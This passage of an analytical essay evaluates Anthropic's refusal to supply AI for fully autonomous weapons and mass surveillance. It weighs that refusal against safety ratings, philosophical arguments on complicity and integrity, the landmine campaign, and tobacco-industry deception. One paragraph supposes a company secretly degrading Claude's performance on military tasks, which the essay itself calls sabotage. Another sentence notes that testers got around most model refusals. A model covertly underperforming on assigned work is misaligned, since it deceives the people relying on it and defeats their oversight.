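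Ranking the four companies by how strict their known military terms are gives the same order. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match by chance one time in 24. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because xAI's place in the military ranking rests on unpublished terms, and the reviewers knew about Anthropic's refusal when they graded it, which may have made them more generous on other questions.

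An older study avoids that problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined eight promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024, more than a year before the refusal.

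OpenAI scored 83.3 percent (25 points), Anthropic 80.0 percent (24) and Google 76.7 percent (23), against an average of 53.3 percent. xAI had not signed the commitments. Two researchers scored every answer separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them before settling the differences in discussion, so a one-point gap means very little. On this measure, Anthropic, which later refused the Pentagon, did no better than OpenAI and Google, which later signed with it, though all three were well ahead of most of the industry.

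In the two sets of ratings, Anthropic ranks at or near the top on matters unrelated to weapons, but it already did so before its refusal. OpenAI and Google are usually close behind, while xAI is far below all three. The refusal therefore adds little to what these ratings already show about Anthropic's general conduct.

### How independent the graders are

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether one generous or harsh reviewer changed the result. The institute is not neutral on weapons, since it organized the 2018 pledge. One of its co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The criticism in the index suggests that this connection hasn't resulted in lenient treatment of Anthropic. The panel also doesn't seem to be made up of Anthropic's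 partisans, since one of its seven members is Russell, whom Turner criticizes for failing to speak up for the company's side.

Shared priorities are probably a bigger source of bias than personal ties. The institute exists to reduce extreme risks from technology, and Anthropic's founders worry about the same risks, so the company produces many of the documents that the reviewers look for. A panel of labor lawyers or experts on the law of war would have asked different questions and might have ranked the companies differently.

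Wang and colleagues work at universities, and their study is easier to check because they published the reasons for all 480 of their scores. But they counted only what companies disclosed about themselves, and they gave credit for a helpful step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

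The index also relies mainly on public documents, and its compilers admit they can't verify most of what companies say. Both ratings therefore favor companies that publish a lot, much as the agency scores favored the Roundtable's signatories. The index does cover some documented harms, such as the sexualized images of real people, including minors, that xAI's Grok model produced. But nobody has yet compiled a record of AI companies' violations like the one that exposed the signatories. New AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois may eventually provide the material for such a record.

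## Ask whether refusing was right and whether it changed anything

Anthropic deserves credit for refusing only if refusing was the better choice. If fully autonomous weapons would protect democracies and spare civilians, a company that withholds its help does harm, even if it is sincere. And even if Anthropic was right to refuse, its refusal may not have changed anything.

### The case against supplying autonomous weapons

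Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes three objections to fully autonomous weapons and calls for a treaty to ban and regulate them. The weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, partly because they can't detect subtle signs of a person's intentions. They are opaque and unpredictable, so it would be difficult to hold an operator or developer accountable for what they do. Biases in their algorithms could also disproportionately harm groups such as people of color, women and people with disabilities.

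The objections about civilians and bias, like Anthropic's own reason for refusing, are about how well the weapons work. They hold only while the weapons do worse than the people they would replace, and soldiers also mistake farmers for fighters. The Vals tests give little reason to think today's general-purpose models would do better than soldiers, although Vals did not test soldiers on the same pictures.

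Better engineering might not answer the objection about accountability. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of it in *Killer Robots* (2007). His premise is that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone is responsible for the deaths. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers warned the military that the aircraft might choose unexpected targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The officer who launched it did not choose the target. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, so using such a weapon is wrong.

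This "responsibility gap" is widest for a machine that makes real choices of its own, which no current weapon does. An officer who launches a drone knowing that it hits the wrong target one time in fifty is responsible for taking that risk, just as an artillery officer is when shells stray. A legislature could also decide in advance that the commander or the manufacturer is liable. The more practical worry is that several people share the blame and none of them answers for the mistake, but this can also happen when a human makes the final decision. More than six months after the Minab strike, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility for it.

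Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a human being should have to make the decision to kill and bear the weight of it. On this view, letting a machine decide violates the victim's dignity. Critics reply that a mortar crew shelling a treeline doesn't consider its victims as individuals either. There is a real difference, because the crew decided to fire and could have chosen not to. But it is harder to explain why that difference should matter more to potential victims than their chance of surviving.

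### The case for supplying them

Amodei himself accepts much of the case for building autonomous weapons. Dictatorships will probably build them whatever American companies do, and a drone that needs an operator's approval is useless once jamming cuts the link. A democracy without such weapons could therefore lose a war or fail to deter one.

The other main argument is that machines might kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic or take revenge, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire until there is stronger evidence that the target is legitimate. Arkin presented this as a goal for research, and nobody has yet shown it in combat.

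Even if Arkin is right, fewer errors per strike would not necessarily mean fewer dead civilians. If autonomy reduced wrongful strikes from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100 but let a force carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrongful strikes would rise from 3 to 6.

AI has already greatly reduced the staff time needed to plan strikes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts staff time per strike from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar insisted that AI is not picking the targets, and other people may review each one, but a reviewer working at the planner's pace would have little time to disagree. Axios reported that Americans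 for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that operators don't become rubber stamps, but a 14-second review would satisfy that rule.

In February 2026 the case against letting AI choose targets was stronger than the case for it, at least for general-purpose models. Nobody had shown that these models could do it reliably, and the Pentagon said it had no interest in using them that way, so accepting the limit would have restricted it little at the time. That judgment could change if the models improve or an enemy fields weapons that choose their own targets first.

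### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government should decide how the armed forces use what they buy, because voters choose the government and Congress and the courts supervise it, while a software vendor answers mostly to its shareholders. This argument doesn't depend on whether autonomous weapons are a good idea. Hegseth put it more crudely, writing that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

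People who disagree with Hegseth about nearly everything else share part of this worry. Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, told The Intercept that private corporations are gaining power over decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Khlaaf was referring to the models' targeting recommendations as well as the companies' guardrails. The worry therefore applies equally to companies that signed the Pentagon's terms, because a model's target rankings reflect its developer's training choices whether or not the contract restricts how the model is used.

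The argument from democracy shows that a company shouldn't switch off a system in the middle of an operation or secretly change what it does, but not that a company has to sell. If an elected government believes it needs a product badly enough, it can try to compel the supplier by law. Hegseth threatened to do so under the Defense Production Act and then chose to blacklist the company. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wants software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way" and would rely on the free market and talks with industry to deal with any harms. But suppliers in a free market routinely turn down terms they dislike.

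The Pentagon has a better case when it depends on a single supplier, because a refusal then works much like a veto. It depended on Claude in this way on its classified networks. But in September, Michael called relying on one model a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon could have corrected that mistake by buying from several companies, without punishing Anthropic.

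The worry about unaccountable companies would also grow if every frontier developer drew the same line, because four or five chief executives would have settled national policy on a whole class of weapons. That is a good reason for legislators to settle it instead. Until they do, the rules will come from either a vendor or a department that can rewrite its own policy. Europe has the same gap, since the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems. Constantin points out that a European developer refusing a military use could rely only on its contract.

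### Respecting a refusal one disagrees with

Someone who thinks autonomous weapons would do more good than harm can still respect Anthropic for refusing to help build them. People who believe a war is just often admire a pacifist who goes to prison rather than fight, and think less of one who fakes an injury. They admire the first for acting on a sincere belief and accepting the consequences, without stopping anyone else from serving. Anthropic did much the same when it held to its limits in private, accepted the risk of heavy losses and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

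But fanatics can have integrity too. Integrity makes a company more likely to act on its values under pressure, which is good only if those values are good. A reader who rejects the case against autonomous weapons should credit Anthropic with sincerity and resolve, but has no reason to think it judged the weapons better than OpenAI or Google did.

### George the chemist

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams told a story about a willing replacement. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless and that, if George declines, the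 job will go to a man with no scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously. The colleague wants George to take the job partly because he is worried about that man.

A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, has to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He rejected the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. He also thought it was an attack on George's integrity to make him drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, since George would then hardly be directing his own life.

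George can do the research slowly without telling anyone, but an honest AI company that accepts a military contract and wants to limit the work has to do so openly. It can keep safeguards that the customer knows about, as OpenAI says it does. If Anthropic had signed the contract and then secretly made Claude worse at certain tasks, the Pentagon would have called it sabotage, and with reason.

Anthropic also doesn't object to military work in general. It is more like a George who already works at the laboratory, is proud of most of its projects and declines two of them. That George could less easily claim that his whole identity was at stake. A company also has no life of its own for its work to fit into, although many of Anthropic's employees have built their careers around avoiding this kind of harm.

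### "Someone else will supply it"

Williams's story is an attack on an argument that arms suppliers often use. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. If this company refuses, a competitor will supply the same capability.
2. The military will then use it in the same way, so refusing prevents no harm.
3. Supplying something is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So it isn't wrong to supply the capability, and refusing only costs the company money and influence.

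The first step leaves out the time it takes to replace a supplier. If a weapon would wrongly kill ten people a month and the refusal delays it by seven months, about 70 people may be spared. The competitor's model may also be worse, which might slow down a harmful program or might lead to more strikes on the wrong buildings. The second possibility gives a company some reason to stay if its model really is the most careful.

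Critics of Anthropic sometimes argue both that its refusal changes nothing, because competitors will supply what it withholds, and that the refusal harms national defense. These claims are hard to reconcile. The refusal can seriously endanger the country only if competitors can't fully replace Anthropic, and in that case refusing does have an effect.

The second step leaves out how one refusal can influence others. Competitors may ask for the same terms, and legislators may notice a gap in the law. Each company's claim that another would supply the Pentagon is also true only because the others reason the same way. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or use weaker models. But a refusal can instead deter other companies from refusing if the government punishes it severely enough.

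Most people reject the third step in ordinary life. A getaway driver isn't excused because the gang had another driver waiting. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that each bomber crew in the firebombing of Dresden was accountable for what they did together because each knowingly joined in, even though so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. A supplier of AI for autonomous weapons would be accountable in a similar way, though less so if it sold a general-purpose model and did not know how the military would use it. But ignorance is a poor excuse for a company that has accepted an any-lawful-use clause, because the clause lets it avoid asking.

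### What happened after the refusal

Replacing Claude took most of 2026, though Hegseth had allowed six months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in mid-March that the Pentagon would need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in Iran operations. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. The Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the removal had missed an end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems.

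This delay did little to restrain the military, which kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements and so, as far as is known, always had a model to use. There is also no sign that the delay held up a fully autonomous weapon or a mass surveillance program.

The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and retrain it, so its developer can't later withdraw it or stop users from removing its refusals. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The next company to refuse will therefore have much less bargaining power than Anthropic had. Michael's remark about relying on one model suggests that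 the Pentagon would have wanted several suppliers anyway, but the dispute probably made it add them sooner.

It is less certain that the replacements are as good. Sankar said the change had "no operational impact", and Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. Sankar's company sells Maven, and Michael had led the fight against Anthropic, so neither was likely to report problems. The users may also have been comparing new models with an old version of Claude. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's lack of tools, such as the ability to build agents, and did not say its models were worse.

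The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's refusal got its competitors better terms. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days of signing. Critics had been comparing the deal with Anthropic's limits, so the refusal probably contributed to the change. Yet two months later Google accepted looser terms than OpenAI's. If the refusal had strengthened competitors' bargaining position, Google should have been able to get stricter terms than OpenAI. By then, the designation may have set a stronger precedent than the refusal.

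Congress has made some progress, though not on the limits Anthropic wanted. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write into law the Pentagon's existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would need human supervision, a way for people to stop them and records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than several Democratic proposals. It would also rely on a Pentagon testing office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

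By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate version had not moved beyond committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate proposal for reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The dispute may have helped these efforts. In April, a campaigner at the Future of Life Institute told Axios that congressional outreach had increased in recent weeks. But there was also a war in Iran during those weeks, and members of both parties had proposed the nuclear rule in 2023.

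### Motorola and the landmines

More companies refused to supply a weapon in the 1990s, when campaigners were trying to ban antipersonnel landmines. Human Rights Watch (1997) identified 47 American companies that had helped make the mines, their components or their delivery systems, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged. It asked all of them to renounce such work for good, and 17 agreed. The electronics company Motorola was the first to agree, in 1996, and the most visible. Like an AI developer, it made general-purpose products that other companies could build into weapons.

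The companies' refusals may not be why the United States stopped making antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reported that the country had made none since 1996, although it had neither banned nor suspended production. Multinational Monitor (1998) gave a simpler explanation, that American stockpiles were full. The country had also stopped exporting the mines in 1992, after selling 4.4 million abroad since 1969. By 2000, 19 companies had renounced the work but 27 still refused to, so the Pentagon could have asked those 27 if it had wanted more mines.

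| | Antipersonnel mines | Fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who refused | 19 of 47 American companies by 2000 | One of four frontier developers with Pentagon contracts |
| Outside support | A campaign that asked every known producer to stop | Court briefs and staff letters, but no other developer refused |
| Was the Pentagon buying? | Apparently not, since stockpiles were full | It said it had no interest in this use |
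| Could it have gone elsewhere? | Yes, to 27 companies | Yes, and it did |
| Treaty | Many countries agreed a ban in 1997; the United States did not sign | The United States looked set to oppose negotiations in November 2026 |

Motorola probably gave up little business by keeping its promise, because the Pentagon wasn't ordering mines. The promise may still have helped to stigmatize the mines, which was Human Rights Watch's aim in listing companies, because Motorola was a household name. Production figures can't show that effect. Motorola could also join an organized campaign that was putting the same question to every producer, and dozens of governments were already working towards a ban. Anthropic had no similar campaign to join, and its competitors were seeking the same classified work. If a refusal works mainly by making a weapon disreputable, one company acting alone will rarely achieve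 much.

### How much a lack of effect counts

Anthropic's refusal probably hasn't kept an AI model out of a single fully autonomous weapon so far. That is a good reason to doubt that refusing made the world much safer, but a weaker reason to think the company behaved badly. It had to decide in February, before it could know that OpenAI would sign the next day or that Google would accept even less. It did know that the Pentagon claimed to have many other vendors, so it could not have expected to stop these weapons by itself.

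A small chance of a large effect can justify a refusal. Suppose Anthropic believed that its refusal had a 5 percent chance of leading to a binding limit, and that such a limit would prevent 1,000 wrongful deaths. By that estimate, the refusal would prevent 50 deaths on average, even though it would probably fail. These numbers are invented, but they show why a disappointing result doesn't prove that the decision was bad.

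The lack of effect would count more against Anthropic's refusal if the company had passed up a better way to limit the same uses, and OpenAI's deal may have been one. Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI controls its safeguards on the classified networks. If it does, signing may have restrained the Pentagon more than refusing did, and Anthropic's refusal looks more like a way to avoid complicity. If OpenAI drops them whenever the Pentagon insists, it gave up the limits and got little in return.

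Companies that signed can't do much to excuse themselves by saying the Pentagon had alternatives, because each of them is one of those alternatives. Each refusal also makes it less certain that another company will step in, so this excuse was weaker for OpenAI after Anthropic had left than it would have been for Anthropic.

Anthropic, however, has to answer for results more than George does. It justifies building frontier AI, which it considers dangerous, partly by arguing that others will build it anyway and that careful developers should be among the leaders. In effect, it accepted the job George was offered when it was founded. Because Anthropic asks the public to judge its main business by the difference it makes, it can't reasonably ask for its refusals to be judged only by its conscience.

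## Compare with tobacco companies

Cigarette makers are the standard example of corporate misconduct, largely because outsiders can now compare their private documents with their public statements. Behaving better than they did is a low standard, but the tobacco cases produced a clear test for corporate deception and include two well-documented examples of conduct that looked more virtuous than it was.

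### How the cigarette makers kept the question open

In December 1953, the heads of the largest American cigarette makers met to discuss the growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. They hired a public relations firm and agreed that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than the others, according to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a D.C. Circuit appeal ruling. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They wrote that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer and that more research was needed. The industry kept to that position for more than 40 years.

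Meanwhile, the companies' own scientists were finding that smoking causes disease. In a 1969 memo quoted in Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, someone at Brown & Williamson, one of the large manufacturers, described the strategy. The memo's author wrote that "doubt is our product" since it was the best way to compete with the facts the public already knew. The companies didn't need to convince smokers that cigarettes were safe, because smokers had a reason to put off quitting as long as the question seemed open.

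Tobacco companies also kept marketing "light" and low-tar cigarettes to smokers who worried about their health after learning that these brands offered little protection. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, the companies knew that people who switched usually made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more, and so took in about as much tar as before. For a time, they understood this better than the government did.

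The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law best known from cases against organized crime. On August 17, 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had defrauded smokers for decades. She wrote that they had "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But she found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

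Judge Kessler could not make the tobacco companies give up their profits, because an earlier appeals ruling had limited her to preventing future violations. The Justice Department had asked for $14 billion, according to Oncology News International's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. She ordered most of the companies to publish corrective statements and to stop using words such as "light". The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her judgment in 2009.

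### Private knowledge against public denial

A company can be wrong about its product without being dishonest. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which executives rarely admit to, so courts usually have to infer it. According to the D.C. Circuit, a court can infer intent when company research repeatedly supports a conclusion, such as that smoking is addictive, and people inside the company accept it in their memos, but the chief executive or another senior official publicly states the opposite.

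When knowledge is that widespread in a company, a senior official who contradicts it has at least shown reckless disregard for the truth. That is enough, so the court doesn't need proof that a particular memo reached the official.

Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied in a 1971 television interview that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, though the company's head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. Scientists at R.J. Reynolds had called the presence of cancer-causing compounds in cigarettes "now well established", but 28 years later the company still described the link between smoking and disease in its advertisements as "an open controversy". A vice president of the industry's lobbying body warned its president in writing that a court might find their basic position false or misleading.

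The judges doubted that a company's intent to deceive could be established by combining what different employees knew, when none of them meant to deceive anyone. The same caution applies to AI companies, where a safety researcher may know about a failure that the spokesperson has never heard of. If outsiders find that a company's public statements conflict with what its researchers know, they have reason to ask questions but not yet proof of a lie.

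Another approach is to look for the tobacco industry's typical tactics. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared tobacco with four other industries and organizations and listed 28 ways of manufacturing doubt. All five groups used five of them, including recruiting reputable supporters and influencing government. But the study didn't include honest companies for comparison, and honest companies also hire respected experts and talk to legislators. Comparing what companies know privately with what they say publicly is a better way to tell honest companies from dishonest ones, but it requires documents that companies rarely release.

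### Liggett breaks ranks

The cigarette makers defended themselves together for four decades. Liggett, the smallest of the five leading companies, with about 2 percent of the American market, was the first to leave the joint defense. It had stayed away from the 1953 meeting but later joined the others' campaign, so its absence was a poor predictor of its later conduct.

Liggett left in two steps, settling first in March 1996 and then more fully on March 20, 1997.

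| | March 1996 | March 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | None | Smoking causes cancer and heart disease, nicotine is addictive, and the industry markets to minors |
| Main payment, for 25 years | Up to 5% of pretax profit to settle a national class action | 25% of pretax profit |
| Help against other companies | Easier access to witnesses and documents | Confidential documents, including papers normally protected by attorney-client privilege, and employees' testimony |
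| What Liggett received | A way out of the class action and the first states' lawsuits | Settlement of 18 more states' lawsuits and about 20 class actions |

Liggett's 1997 admissions were the first of their kind from a tobacco company. Arizona's attorney general, Grant Woods, said, "Someone is finally telling the truth" (Los Angeles Times, *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*). Liggett also agreed to label its cigarettes as addictive and promised to let its employees testify freely (The New York Times, *Breaking Ranks*, 1997).

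Liggett had strong selfish reasons for all of this. It was running out of money, and its owner, Bennett LeBow, thought it would go bankrupt if even one of the first five states suing the industry won, according to PBS. Its legal bills were so high that Philip Morris had been paying part of them. A quarter of its pretax profits, which were about $8 million in 1996, came to $2 million a year, or $50 million over 25 years. The New York Times listed a further payment of up to $25 million a year, for a total of at most $675 million. In November 1998, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion, also over 25 years. A company with 2 percent of the market would have owed about $4 billion of a sum that size.

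In 1996, LeBow was also trying to take over RJR Nabisco, which owned R.J. Reynolds, and separate its food business from its cigarettes. The plaintiffs promised not to block the separation. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, told the Los Angeles Times that LeBow was "the first and only defector" because of the takeover fight (*Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit*). Coffee compared the settlement to a plea bargain, in which the first defendant to cooperate gets the best terms, and pointed out that damaging evidence about the industry would mostly hurt Liggett's competitors. When the settlement became public, shares in Liggett's parent company rose by about 18 percent, while Philip Morris fell by about 3 percent.

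Some of the concessions also required little change from Liggett. It agreed not to use cartoon characters in advertising, but Joe Camel, the famous cartoon, belonged to R.J. Reynolds, and Liggett mostly sold discount cigarettes with little consumer advertising. In a brief published by TLPJ, a public-interest law group, objectors to a later class settlement argued that it gave Liggett complete immunity "in return for essentially nothing".

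LeBow's earlier testimony is the strongest evidence against conscience as the explanation. Under oath in 1993, he said he did not believe tobacco was addictive, and answered "I don't know" when a lawyer asked whether smoking causes lung cancer. The science had been clear for decades by then. The main change over the next four years was in Liggett's legal position.

### What breaking ranks proves about motive

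Liggett probably gained more than it lost by settling, so the settlement doesn't seem to be a costly signal in the sense of the earlier chapter. A company with a guilty conscience would have settled, but so would one that only wanted to survive, so the settlement is weak evidence of which kind Liggett was. Being the only company to break ranks therefore isn't evidence of better character by itself, and the first thing to check is how that company's situation differed from the others'.

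Anthropic compares well with Liggett. Liggett was weak, and settling with the governments that were suing it protected it from ruin. Anthropic was growing fast and defied a government that had threatened to punish it. It could probably expect to lose more than it gained by doing so, even counting the benefit to its reputation. Liggett's admissions also reversed what its leaders had said under oath, whereas Anthropic defended the same two limits in its private emails and in public. The Liggett case is a reason not to read too much into a company's break with its competitors, but it gives little reason to think that Anthropic's motives were similar.

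Liggett's selfish decision also did some good. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, Liggett handed over thousands of documents that the industry had withheld, and the attorney general expected them to strengthen the states' case. The other manufacturers thought the papers dangerous enough to get a court order against their release, and Liggett had to file the disputed ones with judges to decide what the plaintiffs could see. The industry's much larger settlement followed 20 months later. Other leaks and lawsuits were adding to the pressure, so nobody can say how much of that settlement was due to Liggett.

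Kessler later exempted Liggett from her remedies. The Los Angeles Times reported that she had found the company "not liable", but according to the appeal ruling, it took part in the fraud and then withdrew. It had mailed letters about funding research projects designed to support the industry's false claims. Liggett kept selling cigarettes after it stopped lying about them, and by 2006 it had 2.4 percent of the market, slightly more than when it confessed.

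### Advertising against youth smoking

Tobacco companies also paid for programs that were supposed to discourage children from smoking. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, they ran some television advertisements aimed at young people and others urging parents to talk to their children about smoking.

*Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company–Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) tested whether tobacco companies' smoking prevention advertisements worked. The study used commercial ratings from 75 American media markets to estimate how many the average young person in each market had seen. It then combined these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002, and adjusted for influences such as local tobacco policy and other antismoking advertising.

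The advertisements for young people made almost no difference. Among students in grades 10 and 12, each additional viewing of an advertisement for parents in the four months before the survey was associated with 12 percent higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days (odds ratio 1.12, 95 percent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.19). If 20 percent of students smoked, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 22 percent. Students who had probably seen more of these advertisements also thought smoking less harmful, approved of it more and were more likely to intend to smoke.

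Cheryl Olson, who advised Philip Morris on its prevention work, objected in *An Insider's View of Philip Morris' Anti-Smoking Campaign* that the average student had seen only about 1.13 of the advertisements for parents in four months. She doubted half a minute of television could have such effects. She also thought a sample this large called for 99 percent confidence intervals, which are wider and so make statistical significance harder to reach.

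Her second objection makes little difference. Recalculating the intervals from the published figures gives roughly 1.02 to 1.22 for recent smoking, which is still above 1, the value for no effect. The intervals for approval and perceived harm only just exclude no effect. Her first objection is stronger. The study compared places and periods with more and less advertising, and other differences between them could explain part of the result. The harm is therefore uncertain, but there is no good evidence of a benefit.

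Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns*, followed young people over time and found a similar result. Those who remembered the industry's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign were more likely to intend to smoke soon, though not significantly more likely to start. Those who remembered "truth", a campaign independent of the industry, were less likely to start. One of the researchers worked for the foundation that ran "truth", so the contrast calls for some caution.

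These results are weak evidence of why the companies paid for the programs, because an honest attempt can also fail. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress in reducing commercially driven health harms*, a 2025 review, the companies' internal documents revealed that the real purpose of the youth programs was to fight regulation. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris, adds that such programs improved the industry's image and gave it a defense in court. The companies could show legislators a visible effort to protect children while keeping their existing customers.

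An AI company's red line could benefit the company in the same way, by suggesting that a law is unnecessary. The 2025 review also describes a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company, which shows that the industry promoted voluntary agreements it knew to be ineffective. But showing that an AI company's promise has this purpose would require similar evidence from inside the company, not just evidence that the promise is weak.

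### AI companies publish bad news about their own products

The leading AI developers have warned about the dangers of AI in general, which is nearly the opposite of what the cigarette makers did about smoking. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The cigarette makers, also competitors, used their joint Frank Statement to tell the public not to worry yet.

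AI companies also publish specific, unwelcome findings about their own products. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people a week. A company following the tobacco strategy would not have volunteered that figure, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In Anthropic's tests of September 2026, Claude wrote working flight software for simulated attack drones. Both companies continued to build and sell more capable models.

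These disclosures don't show whether the companies pass the test, because they reveal what the companies say publicly but not what else they know. A company can publish its milder findings and withhold the worse ones. Tobacco companies also published research, partly through institutes they had created to look independent. Disclosure can also benefit a company. A warning that a model is dangerously capable advertises its capabilities, and a company that has announced a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. OpenAI published its estimate two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, so legal pressure may have contributed to it, as it did to Liggett's admissions.

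Anthropic refused the Pentagon while OpenAI and Google signed, but all three publish safety tests of their models. In the Future of Life Institute's ratings for information sharing, OpenAI and Google came close behind Anthropic, and only xAI was far behind. On this evidence, several frontier developers are more honest about their products than the cigarette makers were, regardless of what they agreed to supply to the military.

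If an AI company fails the test, it will probably be over something narrower than the dangers of AI, such as how well its safeguards work. Low-tar cigarettes are the more useful comparison here, because tobacco companies sold them as a protection while their own research showed that they protected hardly anyone. An AI company would be doing the same if it assured customers and legislators that its safeguards worked while its internal tests showed that users could easily get around them. Vals AI got around most refusals in its tests, but nobody has shown that the developers knew their safeguards were weak and claimed otherwise.

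The Pentagon dispute offers two possible parallels with the tobacco cases, both involving OpenAI. Its spokesperson overstated the published ban on directing autonomous weapons, but anyone could check the claim against the clause. The disputed document, which included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates", is potentially more serious. OpenAI denies signing it, but if it had done so while telling the public that it kept full discretion over its safeguards, the document would have conflicted with its public statement much as the tobacco companies' private papers did with theirs.

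### The tobacco record took 40 years to open

None of the tobacco evidence was available when it would have been most useful. In *Written Direct*, his testimony for the government in the racketeering case, the historian Allan Brandt recalled that few archives on the industry's role were open to researchers at the end of the 1980s. The first large leak came in 1994, 40 years after the Frank Statement, and consisted of a few thousand pages that an anonymous whistleblower had copied from Brown & Williamson. The company sued to get them back from the University of California, San Francisco, and lost. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced the first studies of the documents, called them "our first look" at the industry's inner workings.

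Litigation then made the rest of the documents public. A 1998 settlement with Minnesota required the companies to place millions of documents in public depositories, and their settlement with 46 other states required them to publish documents online. The university's archive started with 40 million pages, according to the UCSF Library. Liggett did not have to set up a website because it had cooperated early, so its papers are available electronically only in that archive, according to UCSF Library's *Liggett & Myers (L&M) Records*.

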